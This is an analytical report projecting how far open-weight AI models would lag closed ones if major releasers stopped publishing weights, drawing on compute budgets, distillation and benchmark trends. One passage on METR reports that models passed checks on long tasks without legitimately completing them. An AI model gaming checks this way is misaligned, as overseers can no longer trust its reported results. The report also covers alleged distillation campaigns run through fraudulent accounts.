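| Developer | Compute, spending or funding | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100-equivalents (1.25–2.19 million) | December 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | December 2025 |
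| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | December 2025 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | December 2025 |
| Anthropic | $4.1 billion on research compute | 2025 |
| Z.ai | $183 million on research compute | first half of 2025 |
| MiniMax | $142 million on research compute | first nine months of 2025 |
| DeepSeek | raising at least $12 billion | October 2026 |
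| Reflection AI | raised $2 billion | – |

Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* compares figures from the documents Z.ai and MiniMax published for their January 2026 stock market listings with press reports on Anthropic. At its early 2025 rate, Z.ai was spending about an eleventh as much as Anthropic on research compute, which includes both experiments and the training of finished models. Z.ai's spending on research compute was nearly seven times its revenue.

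Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, reports that Tencent is backing DeepSeek's funding round, which could reach $15 billion. The Reflection AI figure is from the newsletter ARPU. The available figures for Moonshot AI and Alibaba are for single models. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max took about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, about three times as many as Alibaba's best open model at the time.

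These numbers go out of date quickly. Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and its spending is growing fourfold a year. DeepSeek's $12 billion would cover less than four months of Anthropic's spending at the July to September rate.

### Meta and Amazon: a choice about what to publish

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.75 times as much compute as Meta's laboratory. If both put the same share into research and used it equally well, Meta would be 1.7 to 2.5 months behind. Meta's closed model Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was about two months behind the closed frontier on the ECI. Meta can therefore stay close, and the lag of its open models depends on how much of its compute goes into them:

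| Share of the laboratory's compute spent on open models | OpenAI's advantage | Lag at 50× growth | Lag at 15× growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.75× | 1.7 months | 2.5 months |
| half | 3.5× | 3.8 months | 5.6 months |
| a quarter | 7× | 6.0 months | 8.6 months |
| a tenth | 17.5× | 8.8 months | 12.7 months |
| a hundredth | 175× | 15.8 months | 22.9 months |

Meta could achieve the two-month lag without giving up any research, though, because publishing the weights of a model it has already trained for its own products takes no extra training compute. It would lose exclusive use of the model. If Muse Spark Open is an older Muse Spark with extra safety training, as Lambert suspects, its lag mostly reflects which version Meta was willing to publish.

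Google and OpenAI have even more compute than Meta, but they also keep their best models closed, and the open models they publish are much smaller.

Amazon's position is harder to measure because Epoch AI has no estimate of how much compute Amazon's AI laboratory uses. Epoch presumes the laboratory has much less than Google's or Meta's. In July, Amazon stopped developing most of its Nova models to concentrate on one frontier model, according to *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026). In December, it unveiled Ergo, an open-weight model for coding agents, built by a team it had assembled only 11 months earlier, according to *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026). Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, less than half as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and uses 55 billion of them at a time.

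Amazon could give the team far more compute, but it would have to take chips from paying customers. Anthropic alone was renting about 500,000 H100-equivalents at one Amazon campus in Indiana at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is half as much compute as Meta's whole laboratory was using. Amazon also earns money when customers run Ergo on its cloud, so it has a reason to keep improving the model.

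Ergo has plenty of room for improvement. On Amazon's unpublished tasks, it scored 65.4, compared with 80.8 for GPT-6 Astra and 85.3 for Claude Opus 5.5.

Nvidia designs the chips many of these developers depend on, so its Nemotron models are also limited more by its priorities than by access to hardware. It has to choose between using each chip itself and selling it.

### Small developers: research costs more than training

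Even a small developer can afford one large training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates a run's cost by converting its operations into chip-hours and multiplying by the hourly rental price. Under the paper's assumptions for ordinary training (chips run at 15–35% of peak speed and cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour), Kimi K2.5's training would have cost roughly $7 million to $33 million, and GPT-5's $80 million to $370 million. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, uses chips less efficiently and would raise both figures.

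Most of the money goes on finding out what to train. Denain and Wu estimate how much of each company's research compute went into the final runs of released models:

| Company | Research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

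The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. *How open model ecosystems compound* (Lambert, 2026) gives a similar figure of about 80% of compute for research and development instead of the final model, citing this study and Ai2's account of developing Olmo 3.

In theory, a follower can skip many experiments because the leaders have already shown what works. MiniMax's larger share for final runs is consistent with this, but excluding its video models, the share falls to about 12%, close to the figures for Z.ai and OpenAI. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but there is little sign so far that followers avoid most of the research cost.

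Counting research as well as final runs increases the leaders' advantage. OpenAI spent about 18 times as much as Z.ai on final runs and 23 times as much on all research compute. For MiniMax, the ratios are 15 and 35. At 50-fold growth, using the ratios for all research compute adds less than a month to Z.ai's predicted lag and two to three months to MiniMax's.

The same method gives a rough idea of what a new developer would need today. In 2025, about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending went to research. If that share still holds, Anthropic is now spending about $24 billion a year on research compute, and other budgets compare as follows:

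| Yearly budget for research compute | Anthropic's advantage | Lag at 50× growth | Lag at 15× growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 billion (DeepSeek's new funding spread over two years) | 4× | 4.3 months | 6.1 months |
| $2 billion (all of Reflection AI's funding in one year) | 12× | 7.6 months | 11.0 months |
| $1 billion | 24× | 9.7 months | 14.1 months |
| $200 million | 120× | 14.7 months | 21.2 months |

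The first two rows are optimistic because companies also have to pay staff and serve customers, so they can't spend all their funding on research compute. Mistral and Ai2 are not part of larger companies with their own chip fleets, so their lag would also depend on how much they can raise. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) does not include their budgets, as it so far covers only the largest American developers.

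These lags would stay constant only if small developers' compute grew as fast as the leaders'. If software improves equally for everyone, the relative pace is

r = log(follower's yearly growth in effective compute) / log(leaders' yearly growth)

A developer with a flat budget still gains from better chips, since performance per dollar rises by about 49% a year. If software improves 10-fold a year, the developer's effective compute grows about 15-fold, compared with 50-fold for the leaders. It then advances at 0.69 times the leaders' pace, and its lag grows by almost four months a year. If software improves only threefold a year, the lag grows by more than five months a year. Doubling the budget every year would slow that growth to about two months a year, and keeping pace would require budgets to grow about 3.5-fold a year.

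Closed developers can pay for much of that growth from sales. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in a year to more than $40 billion in August. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Interconnects predicted in mid-2026 that Chinese open-weight developers would be the first to run short of funding, possibly before the end of the year, and that their models would show the effects three to nine months later. DeepSeek's funding round suggests that at least one of them can still raise large sums. Reflection AI and other start-ups among the remaining developers would need investors to keep making similar commitments, even though anyone can download their models.

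## How much progress spreads through papers, weights and distillation

Compute alone does not explain how close the best open models have stayed to closed ones. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.5 trailed closed models by four to nine months less than the compute-to-lag formula predicts. Lags that short imply that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI got roughly four to seven times as much out of their compute as the formula assumes. Some of that difference may reflect skill, tuning to benchmarks or errors in the compute estimates, but some probably comes from work that other developers had already done.

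A smaller developer can benefit from that work by reading papers, building on another developer's weights, training on another model's outputs (distillation) or hiring people who know the methods. A stop would affect these routes differently:

| Route | Leading releasers withhold weights only | They withhold papers too |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | continues | ends for their new methods, but old papers remain |
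| Building on weights | only models already downloaded and those of the remaining developers | the same |
| Distillation from the leading releasers' models | continues with downloaded models, and through APIs if the terms allow it | the same |
| Distillation from closed American models | unaffected, but the terms of service forbid it for competing models | the same |
| Staff who move | continues | continues, and matters more |

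### Why followers catch up but leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why a capability can spread without the leaders losing their advantage. A developer invests *i* dollars in training. Hardware turns the money into a number of operations, and algorithms turn the operations into performance *p*:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

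Here f_h is the price performance of hardware and f_a is the efficiency of algorithms. As both improve, reaching a given level of performance costs less each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect.

In a made-up example, a leader spends $100 million on each training run, a follower spends $10 million, and efficiency triples every year. A model that costs $100 million today would cost $33 million in a year and $11 million in two years, so the follower could afford it after about two years and one month. By then, the leader could spend its $100 million on a model that would cost $1 billion today. The follower would have reached the leader's old level but would still have a tenth of the leader's budget, so the lag would stay at about two years.

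The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within about a year.

The example assumes that everyone can use each improvement, but Pilz and colleagues point out that leading developers increasingly keep theirs secret. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. A secret method improves the leader's models but doesn't make it cheaper for followers to match its earlier ones, so the lag grows until the method leaks or someone else discovers it. In 2023, Pilz and colleagues thought that such methods were spreading mainly through employees who changed companies. Technical reports from DeepSeek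 and other Chinese developers have since made many methods public again, but if these developers stopped publishing papers as well as models, their newest methods would no longer become public this way.

A follower can also catch up for practical purposes when extra performance stops being useful. Software has read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model adds little. A longer lag would matter much less for tasks that open models already do well enough than for hacking or research.

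### How fast methods improve, and for whom

Estimates of software progress vary widely, partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure of 60 times a year is a weighted average across capability levels. The median in the same data is 16 times, and the accompanying forecast for the following year was about 20 times, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. These catch-up rates include gains from distillation, so they partly reflect followers learning from leaders.

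An earlier estimate, which covered only pretraining (the first stage of training), was that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, a 2.83-fold gain each year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated where those gains came from. They removed improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

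They also ran the comparison mentioned in the previous section and found that the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs, an older type of network, grew with compute. They calculated that the advantage of a better balance between model size and training data did too. When they extrapolated to the larger training runs of 2023, they could explain a gain of 3,360 times, or about 2.1 times a year. Transformers and the better balance together accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For a developer using only 10¹⁶ operations, the gain over the whole period may have been about 20 times, which is smaller than the gain from a decade of hardware improvements.

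The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the results have to be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The experiments also leave out gains from better data and all advances since 2023, including reasoning models.

If most gains depend on scale, a developer with a flat budget would fall behind faster than the previous section estimated. In the extreme case, where software helps only developers whose compute is growing, the flat-budget developer would gain only from better chips, at 49% a year, while the leaders' training compute grew fivefold a year. It would progress at log(1.49)/log(5) ≈ 0.25 times the leaders' pace, so its lag would grow by nine months a year instead of four or five. A developer that doubled its budget every year would fall about four months further behind each year instead of two.

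A historical rate of efficiency gains is also a poor basis for a forecast, because it depends on which model is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can appear to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but no more efficient when compared with ordinary Transformers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objects to the usual exponential estimates because many improvements are optimisations for a particular model size or set of chips, and each has a limit.

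Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the effects of better data and better model designs separately. They took a public training recipe and a public data collection from each period between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on different combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. At the largest budget, the newest data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newest model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. With both changes together, efficiency improved by a factor of 1.57 a year.

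All the ingredients were public, so a small developer could have gained roughly this much from published pretraining work alone. The 2025 recipe, OLMo-2, came from Ai2, one of the remaining developers, so such progress would not end if Chinese developers stopped publishing. But 1.57 times a year is far below most catch-up estimates. The experiment left out synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and used too little compute to capture many gains that depend on scale. Patel and Han also warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text.

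### Shared research and staff who move

In May 2026, Lambert argued that Chinese developers save money by learning from one another's technical reports. When one company publishes what worked, the others can skip some of the failed experiments. Closed developers read the reports too, but benefit less because they are usually some months ahead. Lambert thought these savings could keep Chinese developers going longer than outsiders expected.

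The argument rests on the estimate, from Ai2 and Epoch AI, that research takes about 80% of a developer's compute, but those studies didn't measure how much of that compute sharing saves. If sharing halved research compute, a developer would need 60% as much total compute for the same model, which would reduce its lag by about two months. If sharing eliminated research compute entirely, the reduction would be five to seven months. The actual reduction is probably much closer to two months, or below it, because Z.ai and MiniMax still use most of their research compute for work other than final training runs, much as OpenAI does.

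Developers also don't share everything. Lambert notes that companies often take open-source tools and develop them into private versions. No fully open recipe exists for large-scale reinforcement learning on mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters at a time. The remaining developers would therefore have to work out some methods themselves, even if the leading developers kept publishing papers.

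Epoch AI was more sceptical about copying in its April 2026 analysis of developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute, but it gave examples of developers copying a breakthrough from limited information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months. Its version scored 80.3% on one accuracy measure, compared with 90.2% for the original, and may have used about half the compute. After OpenAI introduced reasoning models, several other developers followed within months.

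However, copying takes time even when the method is clear. A developer that had to start a new training run might need another three months, during which the leaders would also improve. Developers with more compute can also use methods that DeepSeek invented and published, including GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and MLA, a more efficient form of attention (the part of a Transformer that relates words to one another).

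Researchers move from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral, but the largest developers also hire from universities and competitors. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for living costs, salaries at the two American companies are about twice as high. Epoch AI concludes that staff movement does not favour smaller developers enough to offset a tenfold compute gap.

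If Chinese developers stopped publishing papers, Meta, Amazon and American start-ups could still learn from OpenAI and Anthropic by hiring their staff and talking to their researchers. Lambert describes a culture in Silicon Valley in which researchers discuss their companies' technical secrets with friends. Ai2 and European developers would find this harder, because they pay less or are farther away.

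### What distillation contributes

To distil from a closed model, a developer sends this "teacher" many prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to predict them. The most useful answers include the teacher's reasoning, which closed developers usually hide. In the original technical sense, distillation also requires the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next word. APIs do not provide enough of that information, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a February 2026 post in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. When a teacher's weights are open, developers can compute the probabilities themselves.

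DeepSeek demonstrated the possible gains by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI compares their scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on the science test GPQA:

| Model | Parameters used at a time | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
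| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter distilled version kept almost all of R1's ability on MATH but lost nearly a third of its GPQA score. The compute saved therefore depends heavily on the test. Distillation replaced several times as much pretraining compute on GPQA and more than a hundred times as much on MATH.

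Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation cuts the compute needed for a broad range of skills several-fold, which is not enough to make up for a tenfold compute gap. One piece of evidence is Ai2's Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for only some of that saving. A threefold saving from distillation would shorten the lag by 3.4 to 4.9 months at the growth rates used in the previous section. On a logarithmic scale, it would account for more than half of the unexplained efficiency of DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.5.

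American companies and officials think distillation matters even more. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of making more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, puts the total at 44.8 million after a later disclosure about Alibaba. In September, Anthropic named seven Chinese labs and attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

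The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), that distillation was the core of Chinese developers' strategy and significantly shortened development times. They named six companies, including all four leading releasers of open-weight models.

Anthropic competes with these companies and has a commercial interest in stronger limits on them. It is also one of the few organisations that can see the traffic. SCSP describes the counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified, and even accurate counts would not show how much the models improved.

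The companies' results do not follow the number of exchanges in the February accusation:

| Developer | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Open model | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | V4 Pro | 149.7 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | MiniMax-M2.5 | 147.4 |

MiniMax had the most exchanges and the lowest score, which suggests that the volume of Claude data did not determine the developers' ranking. This evidence is weak because the developers could also have used other closed models, and their compute and release dates differ.

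In Interconnects, Lambert considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter much. The other two developers' exchanges could have produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the dataset Ai2 used to teach Olmo 3 to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). That much data is enough to improve a model meaningfully, but Lambert did not think it was crucial to the Chinese developers' abilities.

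The main reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks with checkable answers. A developer cannot replace those attempts with Claude's answers. Distilled examples help at the beginning, because a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. For this reason, Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* describes distillation as most useful when a developer enters a new field, such as advanced physics, where closed models are well ahead. The developer still has most of the work to do after that initial help.

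In February, Lambert wrote that distillation probably accounted for much of open models' catching up, but was becoming less relevant. Later work gives some support to that trend. Lambert thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have helped train GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, although both could still have learned from earlier Claude models.

Millidge (2026) goes further in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, arguing that losing access to closed models would not slow Chinese developers much. They could pay human experts to write examples, as American developers do, or have a model make many attempts and train it on the best ones. DeepSeek had already trained one version of its first reasoning model from a base model using only reinforcement learning, though this was less efficient and the result was less polished. Both Millidge and Lambert have a stake in this question, since Millidge works at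 Zyphra, an AI company that also distils from other models, and Lambert helped build Olmo 3.

The scale of the later campaigns is evidence against the strongest version of this view, since developers would have little reason to make 151 million exchanges if the data were almost useless. But they may have done so because it was cheap rather than because they had no alternative. Interconnects describes API access as a way for developers who are short of chips to buy more computing power.

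The capability gap also widened during the period of alleged distillation. The US agencies say the campaigns began by late 2024. SCSP estimates that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones on the ECI by about 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points that November. The gap might have grown even more without distillation.

Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects that if closed developers blocked distillation, the setback would be temporary and fall mainly on independent laboratories. Large technology companies have their own data, such as the data Xiaomi gets from the devices it sells. Halting weight releases would not change developers' access to closed models for distillation, but if that access were blocked at the same time, MiniMax and other Chinese developers that remain in scenario A could slow down.

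### How much Western developers rely on Chinese releases

Western developers also learn from other companies' models, and open Chinese models let them do so legally. The clearest case is Thinking Machines' Inkling, the predecessor of Inkling 2 Small. According to the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Thinking Machines pretrained Inkling independently, then used outputs from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 to start its supervised fine-tuning. Doing the same with GPT or Claude would have broken their developers' terms. Nvidia also relied on DeepSeek's models to train Nemotron.

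Researchers depend on Chinese weights too. Lambert reports that Alibaba's Qwen has replaced Meta's Llama as the default model for academic experiments. If Alibaba stopped releasing weights, researchers could keep using the existing Qwen models, but their results would gradually become less relevant to the newest systems. They could instead switch to Google's Gemma or Ai2's Olmo, as many switched from Llama to Qwen.

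Inkling depended on Moonshot AI only to a limited extent. Thinking Machines did not need Moonshot's weights as a starting point, and it did the pretraining and the rest of the post-training itself. If releases stopped, it could also keep using Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is much stronger than the teacher it used for Inkling.

Older models may remain useful as teachers for some time. Lambert notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that the makers of leading open reasoning datasets have struggled to get better results from newer, stronger teachers. A student can also overtake its teacher. According to Interconnects, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was at one time ahead of the larger Opus model, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well. Losing new releases would do the most harm in new fields, where no model already downloaded performs well enough to provide good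 examples.

Meta, Google and OpenAI would lose the least, because they can distil from their own closed models. Start-ups such as Thinking Machines and Reflection AI have no comparable model of their own to distil from, so they would have to use older Chinese models, other Western developers' open models or human experts. If this raised the compute they needed by half, it would add one to two months to their lag. Losing the whole threefold saving in compute would add 3.4 to 4.9 months, but that is unlikely while they can still use the models already downloaded.

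Those are one-off losses, whereas losing access to new papers could slow the remaining developers every year. Suppose software improves tenfold a year for the leaders, but only fivefold for a developer that can no longer read Chinese technical reports. If both increase their training compute fivefold a year, the developer advances at log(25)/log(50) ≈ 0.82 times the leaders' pace, and its lag grows by about two months a year. Halving the yearly software gain is a pessimistic assumption for American developers, which could still learn from one another and hire from the closed laboratories. It may be less pessimistic for a small developer elsewhere that relies mainly on published work.

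## Why some projections give months and others give years

The size of the lag would depend mainly on how far behind the remaining developers start, how fast they improve and how long the stop lasts. People who agree about every current model can therefore make projections that differ by years.

### A simple projection

Suppose both frontiers rise at steady rates. If L₀ is the removal estimate in months and r is the relative pace, then t months after a stop the remaining developers' lag is

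L₀ + (1 − r)t

A relative pace of zero means no progress at all, which also describes scenario C once open models have reached the ceiling.

The table applies the formula to the two removal estimates for scenario B, six months in December 2026 and 17 months in May. All lags are in months.

| Relative pace | L₀ = 6, after one year | L₀ = 6, after two years | L₀ = 17, after one year | L₀ = 17, after two years |
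|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| 0.75 | 9 | 12 | 20 (18) | 23 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 18 | 23 (18) | 29 |
| 0.25 | 15 | 24 | 26 (18) | 35 (30) |
| 0 | 18 (15) | 30 (27) | 29 (18) | 41 (30) |

The figures in brackets account for the weights people already had. Kimi K3.1 Pro was three months behind in December, so the open frontier's lag could not exceed 15 months after one year or 27 months after two, even if the remaining developers made no progress. In May the lag was six months, so the limits were 18 and 30 months.

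These limits rule out the most pessimistic short-term projections. If releases stopped in early December 2026, the lag on a public index would reach two years in September 2028 at the earliest. Even with a cautious estimate of a ten-month starting lag on unfamiliar tasks, the lag would grow to only 23 months by the end of 2027.

Within the limits, the relative pace matters most. If the remaining developers started six months behind, they would be a full year behind after five years at a relative pace of 0.9, two years at 0.75 or one year at 0.5. A projection of a gap of months therefore assumes a relative pace near 1 or a short stop, while a projection of years assumes a slow pace, a long stop or a large first-day loss.

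Because the existing weights would remain available, the lag would also grow gradually instead of jumping on the first day. With May's figures and a relative pace of 1, it would have risen from 6 to 17 months over eleven months, then stopped growing once the remaining developers matched Kimi K2.6.

### Estimating the relative pace

The estimates from compute and shared research put the relative pace between about 0.25 and 0.8 for developers with flat budgets or less access to papers. Past scores offer a more direct check. According to Epoch AI, the closed frontier has gained about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. Dividing the yearly gain of open models by 14 gives their relative pace, but the result depends heavily on which models mark the start and the end:

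| Developers | First model | Last model | Points a year | Relative pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 15.5 | 1.1 |
| All | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 11.9 | 0.8 |
| All | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 8.8 | 0.6 |
| Non-Chinese | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | Inkling-Small (July 2026) | 10.7 | 0.8 |
| Non-Chinese | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | Inkling-Small (July 2026) | 10.1 | 0.7 |
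| Non-Chinese | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | Nemotron 3 Ultra (June 2026) | 2.9 | 0.2 |

Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2 and scored 5.3 points higher, which alone raises the pace of all open models from 0.6 to 0.8. Measuring from September 2024 raises it above 1, because that period includes the jump to DeepSeek-R1.

The projection for non-Chinese developers depends on whether Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small has open weights, which Epoch AI's table does not show. If it counts as open, these developers have advanced at about 0.7 times the closed frontier's pace since gpt-oss-120b. If it does not, the record ends with Nemotron 3 Ultra and the figure is 0.2. Starting from a six-month lag, they would be about 13 months behind after two years at the faster pace, or about 25 months behind at the slower one.

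A pace of 0.7 may be too high for the period after a stop, because non-Chinese developers made these gains while strong Chinese models were freely available. Thinking Machines, for example, used outputs from Kimi K2.5 to train Inkling. The pace could also be too low, because Epoch AI collected the scores on 1 September, before Meta, Reflection AI and Amazon released their autumn models.

The same scores also help estimate the starting point. Google's Gemma 4 31B, which had no ECI score in May, now has 142.4 points, just below o1's 142.7. Including it would not have changed the May removal estimate of 17 months. If Inkling-Small counts as open, the estimate for 1 September was about 11 months, because GPT-5 Pro had reached Inkling-Small's level the previous October. That is a large drop in three months, and it happened before Ergo.

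METR's task lengths suggest, but do not clearly show, that open models are gaining on closed ones. Mozilla's doubling times, 3.9 months for open models and 5.5 for closed ones, implied a relative pace of 1.4. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's own fit in October 2026 gave a doubling time of about 129 days, or 4.2 months, for the period since 2023. Using that figure for closed models lowers the relative pace to 1.1, and METR's 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days gives a range of 0.9 to 1.3.

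### How fast the closed frontier is moving

Epoch AI got the figure of 14 points a year by fitting a straight line through the 13 reasoning models that set a new ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026. A line through ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises by 6 points a year.

The earlier Epoch AI analysis that dated the acceleration to April 2024 found that the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. The two analyses agree closely on the newer rate but disagree about the older one, partly because the earlier analysis used scores going back to December 2021, which are very uncertain. For its April 2026 report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI looked for a similar change in four measures, including the ECI, METR's task lengths and a combined mathematics index. It found one in the ECI and some of the others.

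The line for reasoning models reaches 168.8 points when extended to 3 December 2026. The next record-setting model should have a 90% chance of scoring between 165.2 and 175.0. Recent models are above the line but still within the range. Two closed models had 169 points on 23 October, when the line was at 167.2, and Globaia's figure of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November is near the top of the range. The higher scores could be the start of another acceleration or an effect of refitting the index.

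A few months of data can mislead in either direction. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 points on 9 June, and no closed model beat it before September, according to Epoch AI's scores. During that time, Kimi K3 cut the capability gap from about 10 points to 5. A measurement in August would have shown open models improving quickly while the closed frontier stood still. By October, the closed frontier was above its long-run trend again.

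METR's measure is least reliable for the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, because the models had passed the check without legitimately completing the task. METR also corrected an error in its calculation in March, and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to about 12.

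### What a constant lag can hide

If the closed frontier gains s points a year, a lag of L years equals a capability gap of s × L points. A six-month lag is a gap of 7 points if the frontier gains 14 points a year, and 14 points if it gains 28.

The simple projection also needs a correction when the closed frontier changes speed. The definition of the lag can be written as C(t − L) = O(t), and differentiating both sides gives the rate at which the lag changes:

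dL/dt = 1 − O′(t) / C′(t − L)

Here O′(t) is the open frontier's current rate of improvement, and C′(t − L) is the closed frontier's rate when it first reached the score that open models have now. If the closed frontier speeds up, the capability gap therefore widens immediately, but the lag cannot change until open models reach the score that closed models had when the speedup began.

Suppose the closed frontier has been gaining 14 points a year and doubles its pace on the day of a stop, when the remaining developers are six months behind. They might keep gaining 14 points a year, or they might double their own pace six months later:

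| Months after the stop | Lag, same pace | Capability gap, same pace | Lag, doubled pace | Capability gap, doubled pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 7 points | 6 months | 7 points |
| 6 | 6 months | 14 points | 6 months | 14 points |
| 12 | 9 months | 21 points | 6 months | 14 points |
| 24 | 15 months | 35 points | 6 months | 14 points |

For the first six months, the lag is the same whether or not the remaining developers will keep up, while the capability gap, measured in points, doubles. Even if they copy every improvement after six months, that gap remains permanently larger.

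Task lengths follow a similar pattern even without any acceleration. If they double every 129 days, a six-month lag means that closed models can complete tasks about 2.7 times as long as open models can, and a two-year lag would mean tasks about 50 times as long. With a six-month lag, open models can complete 6-hour tasks when closed models can complete 16-hour ones, a difference of 10 hours. By the time closed models reach 160 hours, open models reach 60, so the difference has grown to 100 hours although the ratio is the same.

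The right measure depends on the question. The lag shows how long defenders have from when a closed model first gains some hacking ability until anyone can download a model with the same ability. The capability gap is more useful to a company deciding whether an open model is good enough to replace a closed one.

### AI models that do AI research

Progress at the closed frontier could speed up because developers use their own models to build the next ones. Companies have for years used models to make their chips' calculations more efficient and to write code that filters training data. In his November 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, placed these uses on a broad spectrum that ends with a model building its successor without human involvement. He wrote that AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon.

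This would affect the relative pace because a closed developer can use a new model before anyone else has it. The remaining open developers would have to wait until the model was public or they had built an equally good one.

Some idea of the cost comes from Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Amodei had proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve future models. Lifland modelled a rule of this kind that began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, however small:

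| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

These figures are medians of wide distributions. In the model, each day of waiting delays full automation of research by roughly a day. It delays the later milestone by about twice as long, because slower research at one stage also postpones the next.

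An open developer that depends on public models also has to wait for them to be released. Cloutier and colleagues assumed that almost four months passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Claude Fable 5. If each month of waiting also set open developers back by roughly a month, a wait that long would set them back by about four months by the time AI could fully automate research, and by more after that.

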